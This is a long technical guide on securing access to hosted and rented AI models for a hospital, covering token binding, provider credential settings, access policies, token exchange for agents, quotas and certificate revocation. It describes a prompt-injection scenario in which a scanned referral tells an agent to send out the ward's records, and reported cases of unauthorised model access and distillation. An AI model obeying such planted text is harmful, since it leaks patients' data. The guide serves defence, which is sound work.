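The proof travels in an ordinary header, so DPoP still works if a load balancer ends the TLS connection before the request reaches the API. But the proof doesn't cover the request body, so a thief who captured both a token and a recent proof might be able to send a different prompt to the same address, unless the API rejects proof identifiers it has already received or requires each proof to include a new value issued by the API.

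OpenAI's documentation states that its certificate exchange uses neither method. The table shows how binding would change the outcome of a theft:

| Token the thief has copied | Thief with no certificate | Another hospital program with its own accepted certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access token, no certificate check | Works | Works |
| Token from OpenAI's certificate exchange | Fails | Works |
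| Certificate-bound token under RFC 8705 | Fails | Fails |

Binding gives no protection from an intruder who controls the batch service itself and can use its private key there.

Google Cloud supports certificate-bound tokens. Its guide *Configure certificate-based access for Workload Identity Federation* explains how a program gets a bound token over mutual TLS and how an administrator sets a policy to enforce the binding. The administrator can test the policy by sending the same token over an ordinary connection and confirming that Google rejects it. Google recommends first running the policy in a trial mode that shows its effect on existing traffic. The guide's examples call messaging and storage services, so a customer who rents a model from Google should run the test against the model's address.

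### Four more providers

xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google differ mainly in whether a program can do without a long-lived key. At xAI, the key stays. xAI's *mTLS Authentication* describes client certificates as an enterprise feature that customers arrange through its support staff, and every request still needs an API key. At the other three, a program can authenticate with temporary credentials.

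| Service | Credentials it accepts from a program | Long-lived API keys | Setting to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | API key, with a client certificate as an optional extra check | Needed on every request | Ask support to make the certificate compulsory |
| Microsoft Foundry | API key, or access token from Entra ID | Allowed by default; for prototypes and isolated tests | Set `disableLocalAuth` to true |
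| Amazon Bedrock | AWS credentials, or a bearer key derived from an AWS identity | Available; for exploration only | Deny `CallWithBearerToken` |
| Google Cloud, for Gemini models | API key, or application default credentials | Available; for testing | Configure the default credentials to use federation |

xAI links each key to a team and to the user who created it, according to xAI's *Accounts and Authorization*. A key for the batch service would therefore carry an engineer's name. All of a team's keys also share one certificate configuration, so the hospital might want a separate team for each program that needs different treatment.

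Access tokens from Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory, identify the person or program making a call, which Azure AI Foundry's keys can't do. A program that runs on Azure can use a managed identity, whose credentials Azure handles. Microsoft recommends Entra ID for production. However, *Azure > AI Foundry > Account > Local Auth*, from Turbot, a maker of tools that enforce cloud settings, notes that Foundry still permits keys by default. A hospital that moves every program to Entra ID could therefore still have working keys that nobody uses.

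Microsoft lets an administrator turn off API keys by setting `disableLocalAuth` in a deployment template, changing one resource with a PowerShell command, or applying a policy to a whole subscription. Keys stop working after a few minutes. The administrator can then confirm the setting by reading the `DisableLocalAuth` property, and should also check that an old key is rejected.

Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, offers long-term and short-term API keys. According to AWS's *API keys*, a long-term key lasts until a date the customer sets, while a short-term key lasts at most 12 hours and has the permissions of the identity that generated it. Despite its name, a short-term key is an access token, and AWS recommends it for production.

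Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* reports that Amazon's log shows when somebody uses a short-term key but not when they create one, because the program generates the key on its own machine. A thief with the underlying AWS credentials could keep making new keys.

Those underlying credentials therefore matter more than the type of key. The stolen credentials in Sysdig's 2024 cases were AWS access keys, which belong to a user account and last until somebody disables them. Replacing a Bedrock key with an access key would leave the hospital exposed to the attack Brucato described. The batch service should use the temporary credentials of a role, which AWS issues and replaces automatically. To ban bearer keys, an administrator must deny them on both of Bedrock's endpoints, since each has its own permission.

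Google Cloud recommends an API key for testing and application default credentials for production. Application default credentials are a method Google's libraries use to search for credentials in the program's environment, and they may find a file containing a private key that never expires. The hospital gets the benefit only if it points the libraries to a federation configuration or to an identity supplied by the cloud platform.

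### Moving a running service off its key

The batch service has to keep translating leaflets during the change, so the engineers set up federation alongside the key and remove the key afterwards. For Claude, the order is:

1. Find every copy of the key and every program that uses it. Likely places include container settings, the build system's secrets, shell profiles and source code. If two programs share the key, create a service account for each.
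2. Create the issuer, service account and rule, and leave the old key where it is. Confirm that the rule accepts the batch service's identity token and refuses another program's.
3. Run Anthropic's command `ant auth status` inside the batch service's container. It reports which credential the software has chosen, and at this stage that should still be the API key.
4. Remove the environment variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, a named setting that the program reads when it starts, from every place that sets it. Restart the service and run the command again. It should now report federation.
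5. Let the service complete its normal work for a few nights, and check that the requests appear under the new service account.
6. Delete the key in Anthropic's console. Until somebody does this, every stolen copy still works.

A migration can fail unnoticed at step 4. Anthropic's libraries check for credentials in a fixed order and use the first they find. They start with any credential written into the program's code, then check the environment for an API key, and only later check the federation settings. If the key remains in a forgotten setting, the library uses it instead of federation. The leaflets are still translated, so a successful request doesn't confirm that the migration worked.

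The leftover key may also cause a failure weeks later. If an engineer deletes the key in the console but leaves the environment variable set, the library will probably keep using the deleted key. Anthropic will reject the requests, and the nightly job will stop even though federation is ready to use. A key in the program's code causes the same problem, and clearing the environment variable won't remove it.

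Other software can have the opposite order. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, chooses federation ahead of API keys and stored logins if either of two federation settings is present. If only one is present, it reports an incomplete configuration. The engineers should therefore check which credential each program is using, since the order can differ between providers.

After the last program has moved, an administrator should block new keys wherever the provider allows it. On Foundry, the administrator should turn off key access only when every caller uses Entra ID, because the setting affects the whole resource. On Bedrock, the administrator can deny long-term keys first and leave short-term ones working.

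If the rented model came from xAI, the batch service's requests would still need an API key. The hospital could keep that key in the gateway, so that neither the batch service nor any later callers hold a copy. It could also require a client certificate on the connection to xAI. The gateway would then be the only place an intruder could steal the key from, as LiteLLM was for the organisations that used it.

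## Deciding what an identified caller may do

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic shared the model with 12 launch partners, including itself, and around 40 other organisations. Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced.

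Anthropic has confirmed only part of this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a third-party vendor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It said it had detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems.

The rest comes from Bloomberg, which relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes the central passage. One member of the group had permission to use Anthropic models for contract work evaluating them. The group guessed Mythos's online location from the format of Anthropic's other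 addresses, which a data breach at the training company Mercor had revealed.

Other accounts differ on the details. In Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim*, unnamed people say the activity seemed to be on an outside development platform, not Anthropic's production API. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, an executive at another security company says the users reportedly just changed a model name. VKTR noted that Anthropic hadn't confirmed how the group got in or whether it still had access. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public account of the investigation's outcome.

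If Bloomberg's source is right, keeping the address unpublished gave the model almost no protection. Addresses follow patterns and appear in logs and code, so an operator should assume that outsiders know them. The contractor's credential was valid for some models, and the system apparently accepted it for Mythos as well. A check on which models each caller may use would have blocked the request even if the caller had guessed the right address.

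But it is unclear from the reports whether the contractor also had permission to use Mythos. If so, that check would have let the group in, and the failure was that a permitted user shared access. David Lindner of Contrast Security, quoted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies and said a leak was bound to happen.

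The hospital's gateway could fail in the way eSecurity Planet describes. In the request format that vLLM and OpenAI share, the caller names the model in the request body, and the address is the same for every model. The Istio policy for the batch service checks the certificate, method and path, so it would accept a request for any model behind the gateway. The gateway has to read the model's name and compare it with the list of models the caller may use.

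### Roles and attributes

Role-based access control attaches permissions to a role and assigns the role to people or programs. The hospital defines a "clinician" role that may request summaries, and a new doctor gets it on the first day. One rule covers 400 people, and an auditor can read it in a minute. But the role can't limit clinicians to patients in their care, because those patients are different for every clinician and change with every shift.

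Attribute-based access control compares facts about the caller, the thing requested, the operation and the circumstances. The hospital's rule for clinicians could be:

```text
allow if
  caller.role == "clinician"
  and request.model == "notes-summary"
  and request.operation == "summarise"
  and caller.id in patient.care_team
  and session.used_mfa
```

Most organisations combine the two methods this way, treating the role as one attribute among several. The rule depends on accurate data. If nobody updates the care team when a doctor covers another ward, the doctor can't get summaries for patients there. Hospitals often allow an emergency override for such cases, which requires the doctor to give a reason and alerts someone to review the access.

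A rule can also depend on an attribute of the caller that the operator doesn't know. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports, and restored them after the government lifted the restrictions. Anthropic probably had no reliable record of each user's nationality, so it could be sure of applying the rule only by refusing everyone.

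### Separating the decision from its enforcement

In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose and colleagues separate the policy decision point, which works out whether to allow a request, from the policy enforcement point, which lets the request through or blocks it. At the hospital, the gateway enforces, and a separate decision service applies the rules:

1. The gateway verifies the web application's certificate and the clinician's token, and reads the model and operation from the request.
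2. It sends these facts to the decision service, along with the patient's identifier.
3. The decision service looks up the patient's care team and evaluates the rules. It returns "allow" or "deny", perhaps with a condition such as a maximum length for the answer.
4. The gateway carries out the decision and logs it with the version of the policy that produced it.

The records system and the engineers' console can use the same decision service, so the hospital maintains one set of rules. Engineers can also test a proposed rule against last week's requests before it affects anyone. Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source program for making these access decisions.

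The arrangement adds a network call to each request and a new way for the system to fail. If the decision service doesn't answer, the gateway should refuse the request. That is tolerable here because clinicians can still read the notes themselves. Caching recent decisions makes the gateway faster, but a clinician who leaves a care team keeps access until the cached decision expires.

### The hospital's policy

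The policy starts from the inventory of callers and adds limits on what each may do. The quotas below are examples, and the hospital would set its own after measuring use for a few weeks.

| Caller | Model | Permitted operation | Data | Quota | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Hosted | Request a summary | Notes of patients in their care | 60 an hour | Sign-in with MFA; request arrives through the web application |
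| Web application | Hosted | Pass on a clinician's request | The notes for that request | The clinician's quota | Client certificate and a clinician's token |
| Batch service | Hosted | Request a summary | The day's notes | 3,000 a night | Client certificate; between 1 and 5 a.m. |
| Batch service | Rented | Request a translation | Leaflets without patient details | 200 a night, with a monthly spending limit | Short-lived access token |
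| Engineer | Hosted | Restart the server, change settings, load a version | No notes or prompts | None | Passkey, used within the last five minutes |
| Contractor | Test copy of the hosted model | Request a summary | Made-up notes | 200 a day | MFA; account ends with the contract |
| Gateway | Hosted | Forward approved requests | The contents of those requests | The server's capacity | Client certificate |

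The decision service refuses any request the table doesn't allow. The web application therefore can't request a summary with its certificate alone, so an intruder who copies the certificate still needs a clinician's token.

The gateway can't enforce every limit in the "Data" column. It can't reliably tell made-up notes from real ones or detect a patient's name in a leaflet. The hospital has to enforce these limits where the data comes from. The contractor's test copy should have no connection to the records system, and the translation job should be able to read only the folder of leaflets.

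### Keeping inference apart from administration

Permission to use a model should not include permission to change it, read other callers' prompts or issue credentials. In Microsoft Foundry, a hosted service, for example, a person or program needs the Cognitive Services User role to call a model with an Entra ID token. Assigning that role requires a different permission, which comes with roles such as Owner or User Access Administrator, according to Microsoft.

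Each role assignment specifies who receives the role, which role they receive, and which resource it covers. Microsoft recommends assigning roles to groups. A new assignment can take up to five minutes to take effect, while a change in a group's membership applies immediately.

Microsoft's instructions assign the role for a whole Foundry resource, and one endpoint serves all the models deployed there. Callers given the role so they can use one model could therefore name another in a request, much as the Mythos group reportedly did. If the hospital rented a general model and a restricted one from Microsoft, it could put them in separate resources and assign the role for each.

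The engineers should also check what else a role permits. Azure's built-in Cognitive Services User role includes permission to list the resource's API keys, so a caller with an expiring token could get a key that doesn't expire. A custom role limited to inference avoids this, and Microsoft gives the single permission it must contain.

Keys bypass roles, so roles control access only once the keys are off. In Microsoft's sample deployment template, setting the `allowKeys` parameter to false is supposed to turn keys off. As printed, though, the template copies that value straight into `disableLocalAuth`, which leaves the keys on. An engineer who uses the template should confirm afterwards that the keys no longer work.

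For its own model, the hospital has to separate inference from administration itself, because vLLM serves inference and some administrative commands from the same port. The gateway can limit clinicians to inference paths and send administrative commands through a separate console. With six engineers, the hospital can also divide the administrative work. Those who load models shouldn't be able to delete logs, and issuing a credential could require a second engineer's approval.

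### When one application calls for every user

Suppose the hospital adds a search feature, so that a clinician can ask, "Has anyone on this ward reacted badly to this drug?" The web application searches the records for relevant passages, adds them to the prompt and sends it to the model. If it searches with its own account, which can read every record, it may find a passage about a patient whose records this clinician has no right to see. The model then includes that passage in its answer. Every component has worked correctly, and the records system has logged only that the web application read some notes.

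Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem: a program with broad permissions uses them on behalf of someone who has fewer. Instructing the model to withhold other patients' details is unreliable, because users can often override that instruction with their own prompts. The model can't leak a passage it never received, so the system has to check the user's permissions before adding search results to the prompt. There are three common ways to do this.

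**Filtering in the application.** The application keeps its broad account and filters out the records this clinician may not see. This works with old record systems that can't verify tokens. But every search, export and new feature needs the same filter, and forgetting it in one place can expose every record. An intruder who takes over the application can also read every record.

The application can forward the access token it received when the clinician signed in, so that the records system applies the clinician's own permissions. But the token's audience is the gateway, so a correctly configured records system rejects it. Issuing a token that both services accept solves this, but then whoever controls either service can use the token at the other.

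**Exchanging the token.** RFC 8693 (2020), an internet standard, lets the application swap the clinician's token for a new one meant only for the records system. The application sends the identity provider a request like this:

```text
grant_type         = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token      = (the clinician's access token)
subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
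actor_token        = (the web application's own token)
actor_token_type   = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
audience           = patient-records
scope              = notes:read
```

The identity provider verifies both tokens, checks that this application may act for this clinician, and returns a token with claims such as these:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.hospital.example",
  "aud": "patient-records",
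  "sub": "clinician-217",
  "scope": "notes:read",
  "exp": 1791370800,
  "act": { "sub": "ward-web-application" }
}
```

The `sub` claim names the clinician and `act` names the program acting for them, so the records system can apply the clinician's permissions and log both names. The standard calls this delegation. It also allows impersonation, in which the new token has no `act` claim and the records system can't tell the program from the clinician. The hospital should choose delegation, because after an incident it will need to know which program made the request.

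The standard doesn't guarantee that the new token is narrower than the old one. The identity provider's rules determine that, and a badly written rule could turn a token for reading notes into one for changing them.

| Method | Who limits the records | If an intruder takes over the application | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The application | Can read every record | Every feature needs the filter |
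| Passing the token along | The records system | Can use the tokens of clinicians who are signed in | One token works at several services |
| Exchanging the token | The records system | Can exchange the tokens of clinicians who are signed in | Extra requests, and rules to maintain at the identity provider |

The hospital should exchange tokens wherever the records system supports it. With either token method, the application no longer needs its broad account, and the hospital should remove that account so an intruder can't use it.

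The batch service runs at two in the morning and isn't acting for a clinician, so it uses its own identity and reads only the day's notes. Its stored summaries need the same access rules as the notes they summarize. If the hospital trained a model on patient notes, none of these methods would protect them, because the model could repeat what it learned to any caller.

An outside platform can hide its users in the same way. If a vendor calls a developer's models with one credential for everyone, the developer's servers can check only whether the vendor has access. The Next Web attributes the Mythos incident to a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and a vendor's, although Anthropic hasn't confirmed how it happened.

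### AI agents acting for a person

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses the next step, such as reading a file or calling another service. Suppose the hospital gives clinicians an agent that drafts discharge letters. Unlike an ordinary application, which makes the calls its programmers wrote, the agent makes calls that depend on what the model reads as it works, so nobody can list them in advance.

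An agent that signs in with a clinician's session can do everything the clinician can, including prescribing drugs, and the log records its actions as the clinician's. It is better to give the agent its own identity and exchange the clinician's token for one that names both. The agent should then get only permissions that both hold. To draft one letter, for example, it could get permission for ten minutes to read one patient's notes and save a draft.

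The narrow token matters because text can steer an agent. A scanned referral in the notes might contain a sentence telling the agent to send the whole ward's records to an outside address. Neither the clinician nor the agent's developers wrote that sentence, but any resulting request carries valid credentials for both the clinician and the agent. With the token above, the agent can't read other patients' notes or send a message. It could still write something false in the letter, so a clinician has to read it before it goes out.

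Agents also call other agents. An RFC 8693 token can record this chain by nesting one `act` claim inside another, but a service must base its decision only on the user and the most recent actor; earlier actors are listed for logging. An agent that hands part of its work to another should request an even narrower token for the second agent, because the receiving service won't consider the first agent's limits.

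The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the RFC standards, is extending this work with Transaction Tokens, a specification for short-lived signed tokens. Each token is issued when a request enters an organisation's systems and carries the user's identity and the details of the request through every internal service. A service that an intruder controls can't change the name or the patient in the token. A separate IETF draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), treats an agent as a kind of workload and combines existing standards, including OAuth, without inventing a new protocol. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it has no official standing unless the IETF adopts it.

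NIST's work on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper that proposed a demonstration project and asked for comments. A hospital that builds an agent now can use token exchange, which is a finished standard, but the conventions specific to agents will probably change.

### Misuse by a correctly identified caller

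A clinician might look up a former partner who is a patient on the ward. The sign-in is genuine, the patient is in the clinician's care, and the policy allows the summary. No rule about identity can block this request without also blocking legitimate ones.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says they were copying Claude's abilities by distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Distillation is a common and legitimate technique, but Anthropic says this use broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

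The numbers are Anthropic's own, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) attributes them to the company without independently confirming them. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

If the allegation is right, the accounts' credentials worked as designed, but the people behind the accounts had misrepresented who they were. Stricter identity checks at registration would have made it harder to open 24,000 accounts, but they wouldn't stop a verified customer from copying the model.

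Quotas limit how much any caller can do, whatever the motive. With a quota of 60 summaries an hour, a thief with one clinician's session could request 180 in three hours, compared with the 61,000 requests that Sysdig counted in the same length of time. The gateway should count each clinician's requests separately, because a single limit for the web application would let one stolen session use up everyone's share. It should also limit the length and number of answers.

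Per-account quotas do little against someone with many accounts. Anthropic's figures work out to an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Detecting a campaign like this requires comparing accounts, for example for shared payment details, nearly identical prompts, or activity that starts and stops at the same time.

Monitoring can also catch misuse that the access rules permit. The hospital could flag a clinician who requests summaries for patients with no appointment that week, or a batch service that suddenly starts requesting longer answers. Someone has to review these alerts, and most will have innocent explanations. A careful intruder can avoid triggering them by staying within normal patterns of use. Bloomberg's source said the Mythos group tried to avoid Anthropic's notice by building simple websites and staying away from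 cybersecurity prompts.

Monitoring creates a privacy problem because a full record of prompts would be a second copy of the patient notes. For most checks, the hospital needs only the caller, the patient's identifier, the model, the time, the length of the answer and the decision. If a check needs the text itself, software can scan it as it passes and keep only the result. Providers are starting to offer similar systems. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes one for business customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention.

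## Renewing, revoking and replacing credentials

Access rules limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential. The thief can keep using it until it expires or the hospital cancels it.

### How long a stolen credential works

Suppose a thief copies a program's credential at 09:00 and the engineers notice at 14:00. The thief can use the copy until it expires or the engineers block it. The table shows the worst case, in which each temporary credential was issued at 09:00.

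| Credential | Expires | Time left when the engineers notice |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Never | Unlimited |
| One-hour access token | 10:00 | None |
| 24-hour certificate, with its private key | 09:00 the next day | 19 hours |
| One-year certificate, with its private key | 09:00 a year later | Almost a year |

The token expired four hours before anyone noticed the theft. If the engineers delete the static key at 14:00, the thief will have had it for five hours, compared with 24 hours for a one-day certificate that nobody can block. Short lifetimes therefore help most when a theft goes unnoticed, as many probably do.

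A server normally checks a certificate only when a connection opens, so a thief who connects just before the certificate expires may be able to keep sending requests afterwards. The gateway should close long-running connections and make callers reconnect.

The table also applies only if the thief has just a copy of the credential. An intruder who still controls the program's machine can keep getting new ones. If the engineers disconnect the machine at 14:30, a one-hour token issued at 14:29 works until 15:29, and a 24-hour certificate issued at the same time works until 14:29 the next day. Replacing a static key on that machine does not help either, because the intruder gets the new key too.

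The engineers should therefore work in this order:

1. Stop the program from getting new credentials by removing its SPIRE registration entry and its federation rule. Remove the machine's own SPIRE identity too, because the intruder can use it to get certificates for other programs there.
2. Disconnect the machine, but keep it for the investigation.
3. Block the credentials that already exist.
4. Rebuild the program on a clean machine and give it new ones.

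### Revocation lists and online checks

Revoking a certificate means cancelling it before it expires. The CA can't recall the copies, so it has to notify every system that might accept one. It can publish the serial numbers of revoked certificates in a certificate revocation list (CRL), which verifiers download periodically. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, explains that this didn't work at the scale of the web, where each user would have needed large lists from many CAs every day. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard since 1999, lets a verifier check one certificate instead.

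OCSP was unreliable too, because the CAs' status servers were often slow or unavailable. Browsers therefore adopted "soft fail", which means accepting the certificate if no answer arrives. This gives no protection against an attacker who can intercept the connection, because they can also block the status query. The answers can also be out of date. Ristić surveyed several popular CAs and found that their answers stayed valid for about seven days. A verifier that stored a "good" answer at 08:00 could keep accepting the stolen certificate for most of a week after the engineers revoked it.

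OCSP queries also reveal to the CA which website someone at a particular IP address is visiting. Let's Encrypt, a free public CA, turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025, mainly for this reason, according to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025). At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocation information only through CRLs, which the major browser makers process centrally for their users.

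Public CAs and browser makers are relying more on short certificate lifetimes. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) from the CA/Browser Forum, where they agree on common rules, explains why. Revocation works only if several parties act in time, and they often don't, even when a certificate must be revoked by a deadline. Expiry doesn't need their cooperation, because the verifier only has to check the date in the certificate against a clock.

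Ristić thinks OCSP might still work well in a private environment, where one organisation controls both ends and can refuse any certificate without a recent OCSP response. The hospital could do this, but a failed status server would then stop every connection to the model. A simpler option is to remove the batch service's name from the access policy, which the gateway already checks for each caller. If an engineer does this at 14:00, the gateway will refuse the stolen certificate once its proxy receives the change. It will also refuse the real batch service until that service has a certificate with a new name.

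### One stolen key at OpenAI

OpenAI checks neither CRLs nor OCSP when a customer's program presents a client certificate. If the hospital rented its second model there and someone stole the batch service's private key, revoking the certificate at the hospital's own CA wouldn't stop OpenAI from accepting it. The hospital also can't write a filter that rejects only that certificate, because the fields OpenAI documents for filters cover the certificate's names and its holder's organisation and address, but not its serial number.

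That leaves three responses:

| Response | What it blocks | What it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the name with a filter | Every certificate with that name, stolen or genuine | The batch service, until it has a certificate with a new name |
| Deactivate the trust anchor | Every certificate from that CA, if another anchor is still active | Every program that relies on that CA |
| Revoke the bearer credential | Requests that use that API key or access token | Every program that shares the credential, until it has a new one |

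OpenAI recommends deleting or rotating the API key. This is usually the quickest response, because a request needs both a bearer credential and a certificate. But the thief still has a working private key and could use it with the next API key that leaks from the same project, so the engineers should replace the API key first and then exclude the name.

If the hospital uses OpenAI's certificate exchange, replacing the access token isn't enough, because a thief who has the certificate's private key can use it to get another token. The engineers would have to remove the mapping between the certificate's name and the service account.

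Deactivating the trust anchor can weaken security. If no other anchor is active for the project or the organisation, OpenAI stops checking certificates there, and a thief who has the API key no longer needs a certificate. The engineers should activate a replacement anchor before they deactivate the old one, even in an emergency.

The hospital can make the first response less disruptive by putting a generation number in each name, such as "nightly-summaries-g1". After a theft, the engineers issue a certificate for "nightly-summaries-g2" and change the filter to accept only that name, while the other programs keep running.

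### Replacing a trust anchor without an outage

A trust anchor also expires eventually, or the hospital may want to move to a new CA. OpenAI doesn't let customers change the contents of an uploaded certificate, so the hospital has to add a second anchor and run both for a while:

1. Upload the new anchor and leave the old one active. Add the same name filter to the new anchor, because OpenAI attaches filters to individual anchors and one without a filter would accept the canteen program's certificate.
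2. Activate the new anchor in each project that needs it, or for the whole organisation.
3. Give every program a certificate from the new CA.
4. Test each program against every OpenAI address and API that it uses.
5. Deactivate the old anchor when all the programs have moved.
6. Delete the old anchor. OpenAI allows this only after the customer has deactivated it everywhere.

The engineers should wait between steps 5 and 6 until every scheduled job has run at least once, including any monthly ones. If a forgotten program fails, they can quickly reactivate the old anchor.

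A mistake in step 2 can lock out the engineers' own tools. If they activate an anchor for the whole organisation, OpenAI also requires a client certificate on administrative API requests. The web dashboard is exempt, so an organisation owner can sign in there and deactivate the faulty anchor.

The hospital's own gateway and the programs that connect to it must each accept the new CA, alongside the old one, before the other presents a certificate from it. In a large health service this changeover can take years. NHS England's *The invisible ecosystem that protects us* dates the planning for its second generation of certificates to 2020, with tens of thousands of clinical systems involved. Organisations that connect to the Spine, the NHS's central national services, had until 2 May 2024 to change over. From the following week the Spine would accept only the new certificates, and NHS England's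 *G2 certificate technical implementation* warned that anyone who hadn't changed would lose service.

An overlap is dangerous if a thief has the old CA's signing key, because every system that still trusts the old anchor will accept certificates the thief makes. In that case, the hospital should drop the old anchor as soon as the new one is active, even though some programs will stop working until they have new certificates.

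### When an expired certificate stops the work

On 7 May 2021, users were locked out of TIS, an NHS system for managing trainees. Dingley and Hirey (2021), in *2021-05-07 TIS not accessible due to expired certificates*, record that staff had replaced the certificates by hand on 6 April, nine days before the old ones expired. A month later, an engineer making an unrelated change ran a deployment script that still had the old, expired certificates and put them back.

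A calendar reminder wouldn't have caught this. The hospital should renew certificates automatically and run a monitor that connects to each server from outside to read the expiry date of the certificate the server presents.

Non-clinical systems such as TIS use certificates, and so do clinical and care systems. In the supplier help page *NHS mini-spine JKS Certificate expiry*, Abulaynain describes an expired certificate as one possible reason software can't look up a person's NHS details.

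How early to renew depends on how long a repair might take. Suppose each program replaces its certificate halfway through the certificate's lifetime, and then the SPIRE server fails. At that moment every program has between half and all of its certificate's lifetime left:

| Certificate lifetime | First programs may fail after | All programs have failed after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
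| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days |

The one-hour certificate leaves a thief the least time to use it, but it also leaves the engineers little time to fix a failed renewal. If the SPIRE server failed at two in the morning, the batch service could stop before anyone was awake. The hospital has six engineers and no night shift, so a 24-hour certificate is probably a better choice, combined with an alert on the first failed renewal.

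Renewing a fixed number of days before expiry causes trouble when certificate lifetimes change. A program that renews 30 days before expiry works well with a one-year certificate, but it would renew a 45-day certificate after only 15 days. Encryption Consulting warns that some automation may treat such an early renewal as an error and skip it without any alert. It recommends renewing after a fraction of the lifetime has passed, or when the CA signals that renewal is due.

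The identity provider can also fail. Clinicians who are already signed in can then continue until their sessions and tokens expire, but nobody else can sign in. In October 2022, several NHS trusts had to switch to downtime procedures when their patient-record system, Cerner Millennium, had a fault. Digital Health News' *Cerner Millennium EPR issue now resolved following national outage* (2022) reports that the fault involved the system's interaction with a central NHS server. NHS Digital's statement doesn't mention certificates or sign-in, but a failed identity provider could also force a ward to use downtime procedures.

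During such an outage the gateway should refuse anyone who can't sign in, just as it refuses requests when the decision service fails. But if the records system uses the same identity provider, clinicians can't read the notes directly either. The hospital needs a separate emergency route to them, such as a read-only copy of each ward's current notes on a computer with its own local accounts. Staff should practise using it, and someone should review every use afterwards.

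During an outage, engineers can issue a replacement certificate by hand in only minutes if they have rehearsed it. An engineer may be tempted to turn off the certificate check for an hour instead. This would reopen the model server to the infected workstation, and the engineer might forget to turn the check back on.

### Two changes to public certificates

Public CAs are shortening the lifetimes of website certificates under a schedule that the CA/Browser Forum adopted in April 2025 with no votes against. Hicks confirms in *47-Day TLS Certificates* that the first reduction took effect on 15 March 2026.

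| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

By 2029, CAs will also be allowed to rely on an earlier check of who controls a domain for only 10 days, down from 398 before the changes. The engineers will then have to renew the public server certificate for the hospital's web application about eight times a year, with a new domain check almost every time, so the process should be automated.

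The second change is that public CAs are ceasing to issue certificates for client authentication. The Forum's rules still permit this use, but Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires public CAs to limit website certificates to server authentication from 15 March 2027. The same limit has applied to new intermediate CAs since 15 June 2026.

If a CA breaks the policy, Chrome will stop trusting new website certificates from the same hierarchy, although it doesn't decide which client certificates a gateway accepts. Few CAs would risk losing that trust. According to a Mozilla Bugzilla report, the CA Firmaprofesional reported seven CA certificates that broke the rule and said it would accept a phase-out date of 30 September 2026.

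Many web pages still give June 2026 as the deadline for all certificates. That date comes from Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* (2025), which the newer version replaced. The CAs have also set their own dates:

- Let's Encrypt stopped on 8 July 2026, when it withdrew the last option for existing users, according to Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025).
- DigiCert will stop on 1 March 2027, according to DigiCert's *Removing the client authentication EKU from public TLS certificates*. Certificates from before that date will work until they expire. DigiCert currently limits them to 199 days, so the last ones should expire by mid-September 2027.

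One reason to separate the two uses is security. *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* (Ristić, 2025) points out that software has often failed to check a certificate's permitted use, so a certificate issued for one purpose might work for another. But Ristić suspects that Google mainly wanted to change its rules faster, without having to consider other users of the same CAs.

Some of those users have already had outages. In June 2026 an operator wrote on Let's Encrypt's forum that calls from the telephone network to Microsoft Teams had stopped because the renewed certificate no longer permitted client authentication. The reply in *Request tlsclient profile access for account 3389924466* advised finding another CA. The renewal had succeeded, so a monitor that checked only expiry dates would have missed the problem.

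The hospital's programs should have certificates from a private CA for this reason too. Google's policy doesn't apply to private CAs, so a browser maker's decision can't stop the nightly batch service. The hospital also chooses the certificates' lifetimes and the date of any change. For connections between many organisations, DigiCert instead suggests X9, a shared set of CAs that operates independently of the browsers.

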